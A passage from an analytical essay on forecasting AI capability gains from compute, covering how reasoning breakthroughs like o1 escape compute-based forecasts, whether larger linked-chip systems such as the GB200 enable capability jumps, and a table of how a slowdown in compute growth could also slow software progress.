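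GPT-4.5's large training run improved performance less than the method would predict, so a forecaster who looked only at compute would have overestimated GPT-4.5 and underestimated o1.

In 2024, the table at the start of this section would have given only a slightly better forecast. Its row for software progress includes discoveries such as reasoning, but only as a yearly average, which doesn't show when they will happen. The method is therefore better at forecasting how much capability will improve over several years than which release will bring a jump.

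Two steps are a small sample, and chips may have contributed to both by making long reasoning affordable. The test can't be run on more recent records because there are no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026.

### Larger linked systems

The conversion treats a new chip only as a source of more compute. The main objection is that linking more chips also changes which models are practical. A laboratory that has to fit a model into eight-chip servers may choose a smaller one than it would for a 72-chip cabinet. Once the laboratory has the larger system, it can build and serve a model that was previously too slow or too expensive, and capability jumps.

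Patel and Nishball expected something like this from the GB200. They thought laboratories would become significantly more efficient by designing frontier models for its larger group of linked chips. NVIDIA also attributes the GB300's advantage over the H100's generation to the larger group and software designed for it. It claims up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, far more than one would expect from the chips' peak rates.

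This is a good reason to expect more from some generations than from others, but not to expect more from Rubin. The GB200 brought the increase from 8 to 72 chips, and Rubin's cabinet also has 72. If larger groups of chips lead to larger models, the jump should come when laboratories finish models designed for the GB200 and GB300. Such a model could come out just as Rubin goes on sale, and people would then credit Rubin with the improvement.

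A forecaster can include the objection as a separate scenario, in which a laboratory trains a much larger model for 72-chip cabinets and 3 points per doubling of compute is too low an estimate. Adding a fixed bonus for every new hardware generation would be wrong, because most of the benefit comes only when the number of linked chips rises.

### If compute growth slows

Companies may not be able to keep increasing compute fivefold a year, since they would need ever more money, chips and electricity. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue that a slowdown in compute would slow software progress too. If so, a forecast that reduces only the growth of compute and leaves software progress at sixfold a year would overestimate the next gain.

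Researchers would have less compute for experiments, and they would gain less from methods that work best at large scale. Epoch AI draws the same conclusion from the second effect, but calls the evidence for it shaky.

The next table shows how much this matters. It uses the earlier conversion, in which 30-fold growth in effective compute corresponds to 15 points a year. In the middle column, half of software progress slows in proportion to compute on a logarithmic scale, and in the last column all of it does.

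| Growth of compute per year | Software progress unaffected | Half of it depends on compute | All of it depends on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 15 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| 2x | 11 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| None | 8 points | 4 points | 0 points |

If compute growth fell to twofold a year, progress would slow by a quarter to more than a half, depending on the column. Data from the past few years can't easily show which column is right, because compute and software improved together.

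The last column is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI calculates that the experiments on transformers and older networks, extrapolated to 10²³ operations, imply 2.23-fold software progress a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a third of its best guess, which is tenfold a year. Better data may explain much of the rest. But the first column is probably too optimistic, because these experiments don't measure how many discoveries researchers would miss if they could run fewer tests.

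If software progress depended on compute, each new chip would also be more valuable. If all software progress depended on it, a doubling of compute would eventually bring better methods too, and would be worth about 6 points instead of 3. A doubling would also equal more months of progress if the overall trend were slower. If compute doubled each year and all software progress depended on it, one doubling would equal a full year of progress instead of 2.4 months.
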